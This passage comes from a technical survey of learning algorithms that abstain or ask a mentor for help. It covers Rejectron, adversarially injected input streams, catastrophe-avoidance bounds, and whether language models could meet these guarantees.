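A variant called URejectron determines where to abstain without labels. It searches for pairs of functions in H that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. It has nearly the same guarantee and works with a separately trained classifier, though it may abstain more than necessary. The experiment with near-copied letters used the simplest version of URejectron.

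### Streams with inserted inputs

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs before it can select which ones to abstain on, but a chatbot has to respond to each question as it arrives. Goel and colleagues study a stream of inputs from a fixed "clean" distribution into which an adversary can insert any number of others. All labels are correct, but the learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only when the input is clean.

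This accounting makes strong guarantees possible, but it counts a sincere user's unusual question as if an adversary had sent it, so the system can tell that user "I don't know" every time without penalty.

The cautious learner from the first section, which abstains whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, does well on such a stream for thresholds but badly for most other classes. With intervals, each new input might lie in a small interval that the learner has not yet seen, so it keeps abstaining. Its performance depends on the star number of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which some hypothesis's label on any one input can be changed, without changing its labels on the others, by switching to another hypothesis in the class. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. Without further assumptions about the clean distribution, the share of clean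 inputs on which the cautious learner abstains tends to zero only when the star number is finite.

Guessing helps the learner limit both mistakes and abstentions when the positive inputs form at most m intervals. If the nearest labelled inputs on either side of a new input have the same label, the learner answers with that label. Otherwise, it abstains. Each mistake reveals two new boundaries, and there are at most 2m boundaries, so the learner makes at most m mistakes. Over T rounds, it abstains on about 2m log T clean inputs.

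Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every class with finite VC dimension d, if the learner knows the clean distribution. Their algorithm tracks the probability that the version space can still label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it computes what this probability would become under each of the two labels. If both labels would leave at least 60% of its current value, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more. A wrong answer therefore reduces the probability by at least 40%, which limits how often the algorithm can err. The algorithm starts with k = d and lowers k each time the probability becomes tiny.

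The result is on the order of d² log T mistakes and an average of at most 6d clean abstentions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this by combining the measures for all k into one weighted sum. Their algorithm makes at most

d·ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3)

mistakes and, on average, at most two clean abstentions. For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is at most 480 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

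Developers rarely know the clean distribution, and the learner can't simply estimate it from the stream, because the adversary may have inserted most of the inputs. Goel and colleagues solved this harder problem only for special cases, such as classes with VC dimension 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension d. It assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all its insertions in advance. For any α between 0 and 1/3, over T rounds, the learner makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and abstains on the order of d²·(log T)^(5/3)·T^(1−α) times on clean inputs.

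Both numbers become negligible compared with the number of rounds, T, but only when T is very large. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula for abstentions gives about 2.5 million when α = 1/4, d = 1 and T is one million, which is more than the number of rounds.

Blanchard and colleagues reduced these totals to T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) clean abstentions, up to constant factors, and proved that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff in general. Choosing α to balance the two terms gives a total on the order of √(dT). This guarantee is still much weaker than what is possible when the learner knows the clean distribution. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the balanced setting of their algorithm guarantees at most about 21,500 mistakes, compared with 480 when the distribution is known.

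A simplified version of the lower-bound argument, which builds on work by Edelman and Goel, shows why a learner does worse when it doesn't know the clean distribution. Suppose a million inputs arrive in 1,000 stretches. Each stretch draws on its own group of 1,000 inputs, exactly one of which is positive. One stretch, picked at random, is clean, and the adversary inserted the others. If the learner answers "negative" to every new input, it can make one mistake per stretch, or up to 1,000 in total. If it abstains on every new input, up to 1,000 of its abstentions fall in the clean stretch. A learner that knew the clean distribution would recognise the clean stretch and abstain everywhere else.

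Guarantees are harder to prove against an adversary that reacts to the learner. Blanchard and colleagues prove them only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. It is not yet known whether they are possible for other classes with finite VC dimension.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

All of these learners survive their mistakes and learn from them, but a surgical robot may not get a second chance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. With a 0.1% risk per round, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

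Most theories of online learning require only that the average loss per round tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues require that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds approach the mentor's as T grows, and that the share of rounds on which the agent asks for help tend to zero. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked, which is close to the feedback in KWIK.

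In general, no agent can meet both requirements. An agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor always avoids one. Plaut and colleagues' positive result needs two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online model. Either an adversary can force only finitely many mistakes from a good learner for this class, or the class has finite VC dimension and the adversary can only choose a distribution for each input, one that isn't concentrated on a very small region.

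The second assumption, local generalization, is that advice about one input is nearly as good for similar inputs. If μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action y on input x, and π(x) is the mentor's action, then for some constant L,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

The agent can then mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm, without knowing L, and ask for help when an input is far from those it has asked about. But the inputs need a numerical representation in which the inequality holds. For questions about medicines, that representation would have to place "ibuprofen with warfarin" far from "ibuprofen with paracetamol".

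*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions can't be undone. Without help, this can be impossible. If one of two untried doors leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, the agent can't tell which is which. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rare. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one.

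However, progress can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total shortfall in reward after T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 10, halving the average bound takes about four million times as many steps. Language models typically represent text with thousands of numbers. The agent also learns to match the mentor, including any mistakes the mentor makes.

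### Could a language model meet these requirements?

All of these guarantees assume a known class that contains the true function, or the mentor's policy. They differ in what else the learner needs:

| Method | Labels needed in use | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing k mistakes | After abstentions and mistakes | A finite extended Littlestone dimension |
| Rejectron | None | Labelled training data and a batch of test inputs |
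| Stream with inserted inputs, clean distribution known | After mistakes | A finite VC dimension |
| Stream with inserted inputs, clean distribution unknown | After mistakes | A finite VC dimension and an oblivious adversary |
| Asking a mentor | After requests for help | Local generalization |

A developer could define a language model's hypothesis class as every function its network can compute. If the network has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, there are at most 2^(128 billion) such functions. Majority voting over them could make up to 128 billion mistakes. If a billion mistakes are allowed, the general bound on abstentions has 48 digits. The actual numbers of mistakes and abstentions could be much lower, but these bounds are too large to be useful guarantees.

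A smaller class is more promising. A developer could freeze the language model and learn only a rule that predicts from its activations whether an answer is correct. Linear rules over 4,096 activations have a VC dimension of 4,097. Rejectron's formula then requires more than 260 million graded answers to guarantee at most 5% abstentions on familiar questions and at most 10% errors on others. With only 10 activations, it requires about 490,000, which a company could collect if a program can do the grading.

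However, this guarantee holds only if one of these linear rules separates right from wrong answers perfectly. The probes in earlier sections all made errors, which suggests that no such rule exists. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse the case where the best function in the class is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs. No algorithm can then guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. If the best rule misjudges 1% of answers, this floor is 10%, up to a constant factor. Facts that change over time also break the guarantee, as they do for KWIK.

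Labels are easier to obtain, at least in some settings. An assistant that hands difficult cases to a doctor can record the doctor's decisions as the labels that KWIK and the mentor model need. The algorithms for streams with inserted inputs need no labels after abstentions, but they must be told of every mistake. This is realistic for a coding system whose output goes through reliable tests, but less so for a chatbot, whose users rarely report errors.

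Computation is a problem for large classes. The general algorithm for k mistakes has to count hypotheses, and the algorithms of Blanchard and colleagues typically take time exponential in d. Rejectron is faster, since it needs at most 1/ε searches for the function in H that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples. For step 2, it gives the search n + 1 copies of each training example with h's label, and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite label. But the proof relies on every search finding the best function, which ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee. For linear classes, efficient methods exist, such as the check with two mappings that Khani and colleagues used for questions about geography.

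A system can therefore meet all four requirements (a known class, realizability, labels and efficient computation) most easily in a narrow task, such as learning which of 20 conditions make a medicine unsafe. A language model could read each patient's notes and record which of the conditions the patient has, leaving the decision to Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm. The guarantee would depend on the language model reading the notes correctly. Suppose asthma makes the medicine unsafe, but the model misreads a note that a patient's mother has asthma and records it as the patient's only condition. The algorithm abstains, and a doctor correctly reports that the medicine is safe for this patient. The algorithm then classifies asthma as harmless and answers "safe" for every later patient whose only condition is asthma.
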